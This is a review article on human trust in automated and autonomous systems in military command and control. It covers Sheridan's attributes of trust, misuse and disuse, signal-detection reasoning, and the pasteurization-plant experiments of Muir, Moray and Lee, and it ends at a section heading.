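# Trust and the use of autonomous systems in command and control

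## Command and control, autonomous systems and the meaning of trust

Command and control is the direction of forces or other resources by a responsible person, together with the people, procedures and equipment that carry information to that person and orders from them. Computers now handle much of this communication and make some of the decisions. In the 1980s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the people in charge of such systems will use and value automation only as far as they trust it. Testing that claim requires a clear definition of trust, because researchers have used the word for an attitude, a readiness to act and the act itself.

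### A post, a crew and a computer

In US military usage, "command and control" covers both a commander's authority over assigned forces and the personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures the commander uses to exercise it, according to *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST. Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* defines command as the lawful authority to assign missions to subordinates and control as the direction the commander then gives them.

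At an air-defence post beside an airfield, for example, a radar detects whatever is flying nearby. A computer joins successive echoes into tracks, one for each aircraft, and labels each track friendly, hostile or unknown. A small crew watches the screen, talks to neighbouring posts by radio and tells the commander what matters, and the commander decides whether to fire. Each step leaves out some detail. A commander who hears "one hostile, inbound" cannot examine the echoes behind that report and may have less than a minute to act on it.

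The crew exercises supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in when needed, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, traced the term to an analogy with office supervisors, who give staff general directives. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. The workshop used the term in a broad and a strict sense. The broad sense covers any computer that digests data for display or expands a short command into many small actions, such as one that only labels tracks. In the strict sense, the computer also closes a control loop, sensing the effect of its own action and correcting the next one without human intervention, as when it steers a missile and keeps adjusting the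 course. The crew may be unable to tell which kind they have, because they see and act only through the computer.

Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning. At the post, the crew chooses which sector to watch and enters the rules for calling a track hostile. They watch the labels appear, overrule one that looks wrong, and change the rules the next morning. But the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of every event in it, and might be unable to take it all in even with full access. A crew that checked every label from the raw echoes would be doing the computer's job by hand. So some of the machine's work always goes unchecked, and the crew needs some basis for deciding which part.

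### Automated and autonomous

Automation here means a machine or program that senses, analyses, decides or acts in place of a person. An autonomous system is automation that chooses its own actions within set limits, without step-by-step human direction. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) quotes the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, as saying that autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an authorised entity that may act within specific boundaries. By the board's definition, a system under prescriptive rules "that permit no deviations" is merely automated. At the command post, a program that follows a fixed checklist and prints "hostile" is automation. It becomes an autonomous system if the commander authorises it to choose which hostile aircraft to engage, and in what order, in one sector for the next ten minutes.

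The Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces this definition. Other bodies draw the boundary elsewhere. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and people routinely confuse its subtypes, so the word "autonomous" alone is poor evidence of what a given machine does.

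The distinction matters for trust because it changes what a crew has to judge. They can, in principle, learn the rules of a fixed checklist and work out what the program will do. If they delegate a choice to the system, they must also estimate how well it will choose in cases that nobody wrote down. In practice the difference is one of degree, because a checklist with three thousand entries is no easier to predict than a delegated choice.

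### What trust is

Most later work on trust in machines starts from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See chose "attitude" to distinguish trust from behaviour. They drew on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Researchers who define trust as behaviour will mistake other influences on behaviour for trust, such as the operator's workload or her confidence in her own skill.

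The other standard definition comes from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Mayer and his colleagues had people in mind, and limited the definition to parties who seem to act of their own volition. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes the risk that it won't rain but does not trust the weather, because the weather is not such a party.

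Lee and See considered a tracking computer more like a colleague than like the weather, partly because experiments had found that people respond to computers socially, much as they respond to human collaborators. That is evidence about how people behave around computers, so someone who thinks trust requires the trusted party to have a real will can accept all of it and still object to the comparison with a colleague. The objection is weaker for an autonomous system, to which a commander hands over a choice, than for a checklist.

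Both definitions include vulnerability, which, as Mayer and colleagues explained, implies that there is something of importance to lose. They described an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm done to him. The employee appears to trust the colleague, but he cooperates because he perceives no risk. Similarly, a player who follows a computer's advice in a game whose score means nothing to him has not made himself vulnerable to the computer.

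However, Mayer and colleagues also held that "one does not need to risk anything in order to trust". The risk comes from acting on the willingness to take it, not from the willingness itself. A commander can therefore trust a system that she has not yet switched on. Her trust concerns a loss she would face if she switched it on, and until she does, an observer has only her word as evidence that she trusts it.

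### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, whatever its users feel. Reliance is the observable act of letting the system do the task or following its advice. Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can diverge within a single night at the air-defence post, though people often treat them as one thing.

Suppose the manufacturer has just repaired the labelling program, which now gets nearly every label right. The program is trustworthy, but the operator on shift does not trust it because it marked an airliner as hostile last month. Tonight there are forty tracks on the screen and she has time to look closely at only five, so she passes the other thirty-five labels to the commander unchecked. She is relying heavily on the program, and an observer who took reliance for trust would wrongly conclude that she trusts it. On a quiet night with three tracks,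 she checks every label by hand, although her opinion of the program is the same.

Lee and See noted that operators may trust automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. They therefore argued that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. Sheridan and Hennessy had already noted that operators act on how trustworthy they perceive a system to be, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

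### Following a machine too much or too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways in which reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation more than is warranted, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrated misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty automatic navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They illustrated disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and undermined their benefit.

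Suppose a command post's computer labels 100 tracks and gets 90 right. It correctly labels 78 of the 80 ordinary tracks, but only 12 of the 20 that are friendly aircraft returning to the airfield, because it doesn't have the list of that morning's departures. The crew has that list. An operator working by hand gets 18 of the 20 returning aircraft right, but only 52 of the 80 ordinary tracks.

| Operator | Ordinary tracks (80) | Returning aircraft (20) | Right out of 100 |
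|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the computer | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Never follows it | 52 | 18 | 70 |
| Follows it on ordinary tracks only | 78 | 18 | 96 |

Never following the computer is disuse, and it produces 26 fewer correct labels than the best policy. Always following it is misuse on the returning aircraft and produces six fewer. Misuse leads to fewer wrong labels here, but it may do more harm, because each of the computer's mistakes on a returning aircraft is a failure to recognise a friendly plane and could lead to a missile being fired at it, whereas many of the errors on ordinary tracks may be harmless. Which operator does least damage depends on the stakes, meaning what the people who trust stand to gain or lose by the outcome, and the percentage of correct labels does not measure them.

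Calibrated trust matches the system's actual trustworthiness. Lee and See called the mismatches overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and distrust, which may lead to disuse. The table also shows why they wanted trust to be more than correct on average. An operator who correctly believes that the computer is right 90 times in 100, and knows that she is right only 70 times by hand, will sensibly follow it every time and so misuse it on the returning aircraft. She lacks what Lee and See called specificity, which is trust that varies with the function and the moment.

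People may stop using a system even if it is right 90 times in 100. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of such disuse, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the real event is. Suppose 10 aircraft in every 1,000 are hostile, and the computer judges 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It flags 9 of the 10 hostile aircraft and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so 99 of the 108 alarms the crew hears are false. After a week of this, the crew may well stop listening.

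Automation bias is one route to misuse. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term for the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking and judging for oneself. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, tested for it in experiments that showed participants about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each. Half the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. In one experiment, a "contrast detector" that was accurate 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time displayed its result before participants answered. Participants erred with probability .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right. If they had ignored it, the two figures should have been about equal, unless the detector happened to fail on the harder pictures. The detector's overall accuracy made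 no difference to the pattern.

In companion studies, participants saw the detector's answer only after they had given their own. At the end they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count towards a reward on ten randomly chosen pictures. Even among those who had just learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people misuse a machine when they see its advice first and disuse it when they do not. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments differed in more than the timing of the advice. The first measured errors picture by picture, while the later ones measured a single choice at the end.

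### Two questions

Trust is one of several influences on whether people use a system. Parasuraman and Riley listed it alongside mental workload and risk, and warned that the interactions between these influences, and the large differences between individuals, make use hard to predict. The Defense Science Board (2016), like Sheridan before it, put trust at the core of any wider military adoption of autonomy. But people also use systems because they are ordered to or have no alternative, and the operator with forty tracks relied on a program she thought was junk. In one of the soldier-spotting experiments, only 23 per cent of the participants explained their choice by saying that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

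It is unclear whether trust can be studied when so little is at stake. Participants in those experiments earned fifty cents in student cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten pictures, so they could miss out on five dollars at most. A crew deciding whether to believe the word "hostile" may lose an aircraft and the people in it if they wrongly believe it, or the airfield if they wrongly disbelieve it. Perhaps the same attitude governs both decisions and differs only in strength. But the students may have been showing a habit or a preference for their own work, with trust, under either definition, playing little part.

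## Sheridan's account of trust in command and control

Thomas Sheridan, a control engineer, studied how one person can be responsible for a machine when she sees very little of what it does. He addressed this problem in a 1975 paper, in a 1984 workshop report he edited with Robert Hennessy, and in "Trustworthiness of command and control systems", a paper in the proceedings of a 1988 conference on man-machine systems. Lee and See credited the two earlier works with the idea that trust may mediate relationships between people and automation just as it does between people, though this idea does not establish whether people will use a machine they distrust.

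### From unchecked work to trust

The 1984 report came out of a two-day meeting of nine experts in Sarasota, Florida, and has about two pages on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that a supervisor cannot follow every event in a complex system, and later that she must judge whether the lower-level controls will carry out her commands. They did not connect these points explicitly, but together they imply that she must make this judgement without knowing the answer. For example, a commander who tells the computer to watch the northern sector cannot confirm that it is watching all of it, so she has to act on trust that it is.

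If she lacks that trust, she may spend a lot of extra time checking low-level functions. Beyond some point, according to Sheridan and Hennessy, she will prefer to do the task herself, and will even do it more efficiently. This is the closest the 1984 report comes to claiming that people use automation only as far as they trust it. The passage assumes that the operator is free to take the task back.

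Sheridan and Hennessy split trust into two dimensions, how predictable the result of an action is and how desirable it is. They remarked that if trouble is unavoidable, one would at least like to be able to predict it. A radar that always loses aircraft below 200 metres performs poorly, but the crew can post lookouts to cover the gap, whereas they can do much less about one that drops tracks at random. The operator has to judge the system's reports about itself as well as its performance, so she may trust the tracker but doubt the green light that is supposed to show it is working.

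They expected a novice to distrust a new system and thought this usually appropriate, partly because novices are themselves unreliable. This reason is strange, since an unreliable operator has more to gain from a machine's help than a good one, but they may have meant that a novice's judgement of the machine is unreliable too. They also reported evidence against this expectation. Wood had shown in 1982 that fairly inexperienced operators, offered a computer algorithm for a task, might choose it even when readily available evidence showed that they could do the task better and faster themselves. Those operators may have trusted the algorithm too much or just been glad to hand over the work.

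Sheridan and Hennessy thought that trust should become more appropriate with time, provided the system gives reasonable feedback. Air defence offers little such feedback, because a crew can go years without seeing a hostile aircraft, and so without learning whether the computer would recognise one.

*I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways to make autonomous systems trustworthy to their users, credits Sheridan and Hennessy with perhaps the first formal treatment of the relationship between an operator and a supervisory control system. It also faults them for attending to the designer's trust in the parts of the system and overlooking what the system should display to the operator. The criticism is only partly fair, because Sheridan and Hennessy did say that an operator with biased trust might need better diagnostics, and that designers should make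 some aspects of performance more transparent. But they didn't say what such a display would contain, and they doubted that greater transparency would necessarily increase trust. Their 1984 report tested nothing and ended by asking for research towards a theory of trust.

### The seven attributes

In the 1988 paper, Sheridan proposed seven "attributes or causes" of trust and claimed that they should allow researchers to define trust operationally, measure it and model it, according to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL. The short definitions below come from *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019), which sets out the list again. The air-defence examples are added as illustrations.

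Automation is reliable to the extent that it avoids errors. A program that correctly labels 97 of 100 tracks is more reliable than one that correctly labels 90. A crew can count the errors only if someone later tells them what each aircraft was.

Usefulness is the ability to do what is most important, for example in weighing benefits against drawbacks. The labelling program described earlier was right on 90 tracks in 100 but failed on 8 of the 20 friendly aircraft coming home. If the crew most needs help recognising those aircraft, the program is not very useful, even though it is reliable overall.

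Robustness is the ability to perform variations of the task. Suppose the manufacturer tested the tracker on airliners at cruising height, but the enemy sends small drones over the treetops and jams the radar. The crew can infer little from the test error rate about how well the tracker will work in these conditions. A robust tracker would still track the drones.

Sheridan used "understandability" to mean that automation shows how and why it is acting as it is. If a screen only labels an aircraft "hostile", the crew cannot assess the reasons for the label. If the screen also shows that the aircraft is descending and has not answered an identification signal, an operator who knows that its transponder broke that morning can discount the missing answer.

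Explication of intent means that the automation shows the user what it will do next, for instance that it will assign a missile to track 14 in twenty seconds. Without this, a system could explain every past decision well and still surprise its crew with the next one.

Familiarity comes from the user's past experience with the automation. For example, a crew that has used the same program in exercises for two years knows that it tends to mislabel helicopters. It is doubtful whether people count familiarity as part of trust. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), a study for the US Air Force, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English to sort 138 words by their relation to trust. The students' ratings put "familiarity" among the words unrelated to trust, and the researchers kept it only for continuity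 with earlier questionnaires. The sample was small, and the students were judging only what the word "trust" means, so familiarity could still cause trust.

Dependence is how far the user relies on the automation compared with other ways of doing the task. A post with a second radar and lookouts depends less on the tracker than a bunker with only one screen.

Kelly and colleagues judged that later work on measurement largely supported Sheridan's claim for these attributes. That seems generous. Jian and colleagues pointed out that researchers had built the existing trust questionnaires on different theories, without first identifying the components of trust by experiment. A questionnaire with an item for each attribute shows that people can answer the items, but it doesn't show that the seven attributes cause trust.

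### The machine's share and the user's

In 2019 Sheridan divided the list of seven attributes into two groups, because researchers often confuse trustworthiness with trust. The first five, from reliability to explication of intent, are properties of the automation and make up its trustworthiness. The other two, familiarity and dependence, belong to the user and are attributes of trust. He called all seven objective, meaning that someone could conceivably measure them. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his graph of the distinction, which has trust on one axis and trustworthiness on the other, with misuse and disuse in opposite corners.

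Some attributes are hard to classify under this division. Understandability depends on the user, and Sheridan wrote that only a narrow subset of users will be competent to understand any particular kind of automation. For large deep-learning networks, he thought it was essentially impossible for anyone to understand how the automation reached a decision. Dependence is even harder to classify. The operator with forty tracks on her screen depended heavily on a program she thought was bad. If dependence is an attribute of trust, she trusted the program, and trust can no longer be distinguished from reliance.

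Sheridan's definition of trust raises the same difficulty. He defines trust in a particular automation as a person's propensity "to submit to vulnerability and unpredictability, and nevertheless to use that automation". An investigator can measure it by what the person says or writes about her intentions, or by how she physically uses the machine. This definition also requires vulnerability, so someone with nothing to lose does not meet it. But because it includes use, an investigator who follows it may count mere reliance as trust.

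No single attribute matters most in every setting. Sheridan's example is the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor to stop the reaction. It must work immediately and without an operator on the rare occasions when it is needed, and a needless shutdown is very expensive. Statistical reliability is therefore critical, and he considered nearly all the other attributes irrelevant. He put an espresso machine at the other extreme. A buyer may return one that makes good coffee because its colour is gaudy or because she cannot follow the instructions. An air-defence post contains both sorts of equipment. The circuit that stops a missile launcher from pointing at the crew's own bunker resembles the control rods. The program that recommends targets is closer to the espresso machine, because someone has to understand its recommendations.

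Sheridan recommended asking the expected users of each kind of automation, such as airline pilots or anaesthesiologists, to rank or weight the attributes of trust. Members of the general public, if asked about "automation in general", would disagree so much that their answers might not apply to any particular system. By the same reasoning, a ranking by students is weak evidence of what an air-defence crew would put first.

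The same paper adds six attributes taken from the moral psychologist Jonathan Haidt: care, liberty, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sheridan expected trust in more intelligent automation to become more like trust in a person, but he gave most of the moral terms an engineering meaning. Loyalty, for example, is the degree to which the automation records and adapts to how each user works, and sanctity mostly means politeness in speech and display.

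Sheridan also proposed that automation could track how far its user deserves trust. If a driver repeatedly runs the fuel tank close to empty, the car could switch on the warning light a little earlier. A flight computer that cannot interpret a command could ask whether the pilot meant a particular waypoint. Some of his measures were coercive, such as disabling controls that the user tends to misuse. At a command post, the computer would then be deciding how much to rely on the commander, rather than the other way around. He called the paper "a concept paper lacking empirical data" and offered these additions as hypotheses.

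### Trust as signal detection

Sheridan and Hennessy had suggested that trust is at least partly a matter of statistical confidence in what a part of the system will do, and of the expected consequences. In a second paper of the same year, *Extending Three Existing Models to Analysis of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) proposed modeling trust with existing tools, including signal detection theory.

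Signal detection theory describes decisions made on uncertain evidence. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) summarises the standard version, in which the world is in one of two states, signal or noise, and the observer usually answers yes or no. For a supervisor deciding whether to act on an alarm, a hostile aircraft is the signal and a harmless one is noise. Acting on a hostile aircraft is a hit, and failing to act on it is a miss. Acting on a harmless one is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is correct.

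Signal detection theory measures accuracy separately from bias, which is the observer's readiness to say yes. An operator who calls every aircraft hostile will never miss a hostile one, but she is no better than chance at telling hostile aircraft from others. As Parasuraman and colleagues note, the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two working together, which makes the theory well suited to supervisory control.

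The costs of errors affect the criterion, which is the amount of evidence the observer requires before she says yes. In the earlier example, 10 of every 1,000 aircraft are hostile, and only 9 of the computer's 108 alarms are real. Suppose the supervisor can respond to an alarm by sending up a fighter to look. Sending one after a harmless aircraft costs 1 unit, and correct decisions cost nothing. Ignoring a real alarm costs 5 units, because the intruder can reach only an empty hangar.

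If she answers every alarm, she wastes 99 flights and loses 99 units. If she ignores them all, she misses 9 hostile aircraft and loses 45, so she does better to ignore them. Then the ground crew moves into the hangar to sleep, and a miss costs 50 units. Ignoring the alarms now loses 450 units, while answering them still loses 99. (The tenth hostile aircraft, which the computer never flags, adds the same loss either way.)

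The general rule compares how likely the evidence is if the aircraft is hostile with how likely it is if the aircraft is harmless. The supervisor should act when that ratio exceeds

(harmless aircraft ÷ hostile aircraft) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The computer raises an alarm for 90 per cent of hostile aircraft and 10 per cent of harmless ones, so a hostile aircraft is nine times as likely to trigger an alarm as a harmless one.

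| Cost of a miss | Ratio required | Ratio of the alarm | Loss if she ignores all 108 alarms | Loss if she answers all 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99 × 1/5 = 19.8 | 9 | 45 | 99 |
| 50 | 99 × 1/50 = 1.98 | 9 | 450 | 99 |

If a miss is ten times as harmful, she should require a tenth as much evidence. She should then obey the computer instead of ignoring it, even though the computer is no better and her opinion of it has not changed. But if her only response is a missile, shooting down a harmless aircraft might do as much harm as a miss, 50 units. The required ratio would then rise to 99, and the same alarm would fall far short of it.

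Trust affects the decision through the supervisor's own estimate of the ratio. Suppose she wrongly believes that the computer flags 60 per cent of hostile aircraft and 40 per cent of harmless ones. She will assign an alarm a ratio of only 1.5 and ignore it even when people are asleep in the hangar, at a loss of 450 units instead of 99. This is disuse in the ordinary sense. But an observer who saw only that she ignored the alarms could not tell whether she distrusted the computer or thought the hangar was empty. To infer trust from reliance, the observer has to know what she believed she could lose.

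This account describes what a supervisor should do, but people do not reliably do it. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017) reports experiments in which people judged whether orange or blue dots dominated an image, sometimes with help from an automated aid that was 93 per cent accurate. With the aid, they fell well short of the statistical ideal, and their performance was closest to that of the two least efficient strategies the researchers modelled.

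Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, found that participants attended only to how often the alarm went off and ignored the rest of the automation's behaviour. In their model, this happened because the rewards were simple and trusting the automation had no explicit downside. If this explanation is right, participants didn't learn the difference between a miss and a false alarm because they had no reason to care about it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a crew with such a reason would behave.

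### Is trust a precondition?

Schoeller and colleagues write that trust is widely recognised as a precondition of "(successful) human-machine interactions", citing Sheridan along with Lee and See. Sheridan put it less strongly in *Individual Differences*, writing that proper use is "highly dependent on operator trust" and that trust plays a major role in use, misuse and disuse. Jian and colleagues cite his 1988 paper for a still weaker claim, that trust can affect how much people accept and rely on automation.

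On the strict reading, nobody uses a machine without trusting it. An awkward case for this reading is the short-term conflict alert, which warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft are getting too close. Kelly and colleagues describe a Dutch survey in which controllers valued reliability highly in new systems. Yet controllers had come to rely on this alert despite its known reliability problems. Kelly and colleagues answered that controllers will trust a tool if they understand its limits and can clearly see its benefits. That may be true, but it comes close to counting any sensible reliance as trust, and on those terms no case could refute the strict reading. Kelly and colleagues also noted that British evaluations of the alert never used the word "trust", and that controllers seem to care whether a tool works rather than think in terms of trusting it.

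On a weaker reading, close to Parasuraman and Riley's, trust is one of several things that affect whether an operator uses the machine. Self-confidence is another, since an operator who thinks poorly of the machine may think even less of her own skill. The stakes also matter, by the arithmetic above. Trust raises or lowers use, but other factors can outweigh it. This reading fits the 1984 report quite well, because the operator there compares using the machine with doing the job herself.

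Some arrangements require little trust from the operator. Kelly and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan originated. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves, so she can stop it by doing nothing if she distrusts it. At level 6 it acts unless she vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 it ignores her. Sheridan's reactor shutdown belongs near the top of this scale. Events can also move too fast for an operator to revise her trust or make a decision, and the automation specialist Toshiyuki Inagaki concluded that the machine must then have the authority to act. Lower on the scale, a crew under orders to follow the computer's advice can obey without believing it.

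Someone still chose the level and gave the order, so perhaps the trust that matters is further up the chain of command. People higher up can misjudge those below them. In the Dutch survey, managers tended to expect controllers to distrust new technology, while over 60 per cent of the controllers denied that they did. Adoption also doesn't always depend on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy observed in 1984 that government and industry seemed compelled to adopt computer technology merely because it was available, whether or not the art and science of design were ready. Trust plays no part in that account of adoption, although the same report argued that trust was important.

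Trust may be needed to use the system well. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomy and nuclear weapons, warns that distrust can make people unwilling to deploy a system or to use it properly. These failures are separate, because a commander can order a distrustful crew to switch the computer on but cannot easily stop them from rechecking every label until the aircraft is overhead. The bracketed "successful" in Schoeller and colleagues' sentence allows for this reading. To find out whether trust is needed to use a system at all or only to use it well, an experimenter would have to let people refuse the machine, and ask them how far they trusted it rather than infer their trust from how they used it.

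## The first experiments: a simulated pasteurization plant

The psychologists Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray tested the link between trust and use by having people run a simulated milk pasteurization plant. The operators could switch the pump between automatic and manual control whenever they liked. They also rated their trust in the pump on a questionnaire, so Muir and Moray could compare trust with use instead of inferring one from the other.

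### Muir's theory

Muir published her theory in two papers, in 1987 and 1994. She assumed that trust in a machine develops much as trust in a person does, and combined two existing accounts of trust between people. Jieun Lee's doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), describes both accounts and repeats the plant experiment.

The sociologist Bernard Barber had divided trust into three expectations. A patient who trusts a surgeon expects the laws of biology to keep holding (persistence), the surgeon to be skilled (technical competence), and the surgeon to put the patient's interests first (fiduciary responsibility). For a pump, competence meant delivering the flow the operator asked for, and responsibility meant doing the job its designers gave it, which was to keep the volume of milk steady.

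The other account came from a 1985 study of close relationships by Rempel and colleagues, who held that the basis of trust changes as a relationship matures. People first rely on their partner's predictability, then judge the partner to be dependable, and finally have faith that the partner will behave well in new situations. Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. A new operator would notice that the pump responds in the same way each time, come to regard it as dependable, and eventually expect it to cope with conditions the operator had never seen. Muir's theory is easier to refute than Sheridan's list of seven attributes because it predicts an order.

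### The plant

The operator's screen shows raw milk running into a main vat, from which a pump sends it through a heater to a valve. In Jieun Lee's reconstruction of the program, milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and colder milk returns to the main vat. The operator tries to produce as much pasteurized milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry, which crashes the plant. She always controls the heater by hand, but she can either type in a target flow for the pump or switch it to automatic, which matches the flow to the rate at which milk is arriving.

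The experimenters varied the accuracy of the pump's control and of its display. Each could be accurate, 10 per cent too high every time, or randomly wrong. With both constant errors, an operator who asks for 20 litres a second gets 22 and reads 24.2 on the screen. The three control settings and three display settings make nine plants, and every operator ran all nine. The operators knew that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective in some plants, but not which plants or how.

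After every run, participants answered questions by marking a 100-millimetre line from "not at all" to "extremely high". The questions included how far they trusted the pump, how far they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment, and how far it would cope with other states of the system in future.

### Trust, use and monitoring

Muir and Moray found in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) that, in this plant, operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. For example, a pump that always runs 10 per cent too fast need not waste any milk, because an operator who wants 22 litres a second can ask for 20. It may still be sensible to trust such a pump less, since a harmless error is evidence of what the pump might do when an error would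 matter.

Operators used automation they trusted and worked by hand when they distrusted it. They also watched trusted automation less. This is the main benefit of trust for a supervisor who can't check everything, but it is also how misuse starts, because an operator who has stopped watching the pump will be slow to notice when it goes wrong. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to a separate component. For example, an operator who noticed an error in the pump's display might also doubt the pump's control, but would not distrust the rest of the plant.

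These results come from operators who ran the pump in automatic for only 11.67 per cent of the time on average, according to Jieun Lee. When Lee repeated the experiment in Japan about thirty years later, with twelve male students, the figure was 63.9 per cent, and other results changed too.

| | Muir and Moray | Jieun Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the pump in automatic | 11.67% | 63.9% |
| Faults that lowered overall trust | Control and display | Display only |
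| Expectation that best predicted trust | Competence | Responsibility |
| What trust rested on over time | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout |

Neither experiment produced the order that Muir had predicted, and the first produced exactly the reverse. Faith could come first because an operator new to the plant has no record to go on, so her rating can reflect little more than a general hope that the pump will work. But this explanation doesn't account for the Japanese result.

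Lee's experiment is only a moderately good check on the original. Lee had to guess some settings from an incomplete description, so the plants may have differed. Some of the students also could not tell what was wrong with the pump. That may be why control faults did not change their trust.

In Lee's data, trust did correlate with use, at .31 with time in automatic and −.48 with the number of manual adjustments. The first figure means that trust ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in time in automatic. The 324 ratings came from only nine people, since Lee excluded three who crashed the plant. Three of the nine ran the pump only by hand, and another three ran it only in automatic. Their ratings could rise and fall from run to run without any effect on what they did, so much of the correlation must come from differences between people. It is weak evidence that a given operator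 will start using a machine when her trust in it rises.

### Trust minus self-confidence

John Lee, then a doctoral student supervised by Moray, thought that operators weigh their trust in the automation against how well they would do the job themselves. Lee and Moray used a version of the plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could run automatically or manually, and asked operators to rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

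Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments. In the first, a fault affected trust over several later trials, not just the one in which it happened. A later study of how people adjust their trust from moment to moment as they use automation, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), cites Lee and Moray among others for the finding that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. The second experiment produced a model of use, which in outline is

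use of automatic control = a × (previous use) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + chance,

where a and b are constants estimated from the data. The model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. That is a far better fit than a tenth, but trust doesn't deserve all the credit. People tend to go on doing what they were doing, so previous use alone may predict a good deal, and the bias term absorbs whatever is peculiar to each operator. The third experiment offers some reassurance about the biases, because they matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, operators monitored untrusted automation more often, which agrees with Muir and Moray.

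The model is easier to follow in a later version that specifies when an operator will switch. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, subtracted self-confidence from trust and assumed that the operator switches only when the difference passes a threshold. Suppose two operators start with the same trust in an automatic pump, 90 out of 100. One consistently rates her own skill at 60 and the other at 40. A fault then cuts the pump's capability from 90 to 20. After each trial, trust moves halfway from its old value to the pump's current capability. An operator takes over when her trust is more than 27 points below her self-confidence. The halfway step and the threshold are Gao and Lee's values on a scale of 100, and the example leaves out chance variation.

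| Trials since the fault | Trust (both operators) | Trust minus self-confidence, confident operator | Trust minus self-confidence, less confident operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | +30 | +50 |
| 1 | 55 | −5 | +15 |
| 2 | 37.5 | −22.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 28.8 | −31.2 (takes over) | −11.2 |
| 4 | 24.4 | | −15.6 |

The confident operator takes over after the third trial. The less confident one never does, because her trust levels off near 20, only 20 points below her self-confidence. By the fourth trial her trust is well calibrated, close to the level the pump's performance warrants, but she is still misusing the pump, since she would do better by hand.

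If an engineer now repairs the pump, the same arithmetic predicts that the confident operator will return to automatic after five more trials. But this assumes she can see how well the automatic controller would be doing while she runs the pump by hand. Gao and Lee contrasted air traffic control radar, which controllers can watch working even if they don't accept its information, with a photocopier's automatic sorter, which people can judge only by using it. An operator who has stopped using equipment like the sorter may never find out that it works again.

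Gao and Lee's model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in reliance in data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant. Because they chose some of the model's settings to fit those same data, the result shows that the model can describe such behaviour but doesn't establish that it would have predicted it.

One result is also hard to explain with the model. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) reported that operators switched to manual when a fault disabled automatic control. When a disturbance disrupted manual control, very few switched to automatic, and the rest continued by hand even when it led to a catastrophic failure of the plant. Switching took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so the effort of switching doesn't explain their choice. A model with a bias term can fit these operators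 if their bias towards manual control is large enough, but then trust explains very little of their behaviour.

### One bad drone among four

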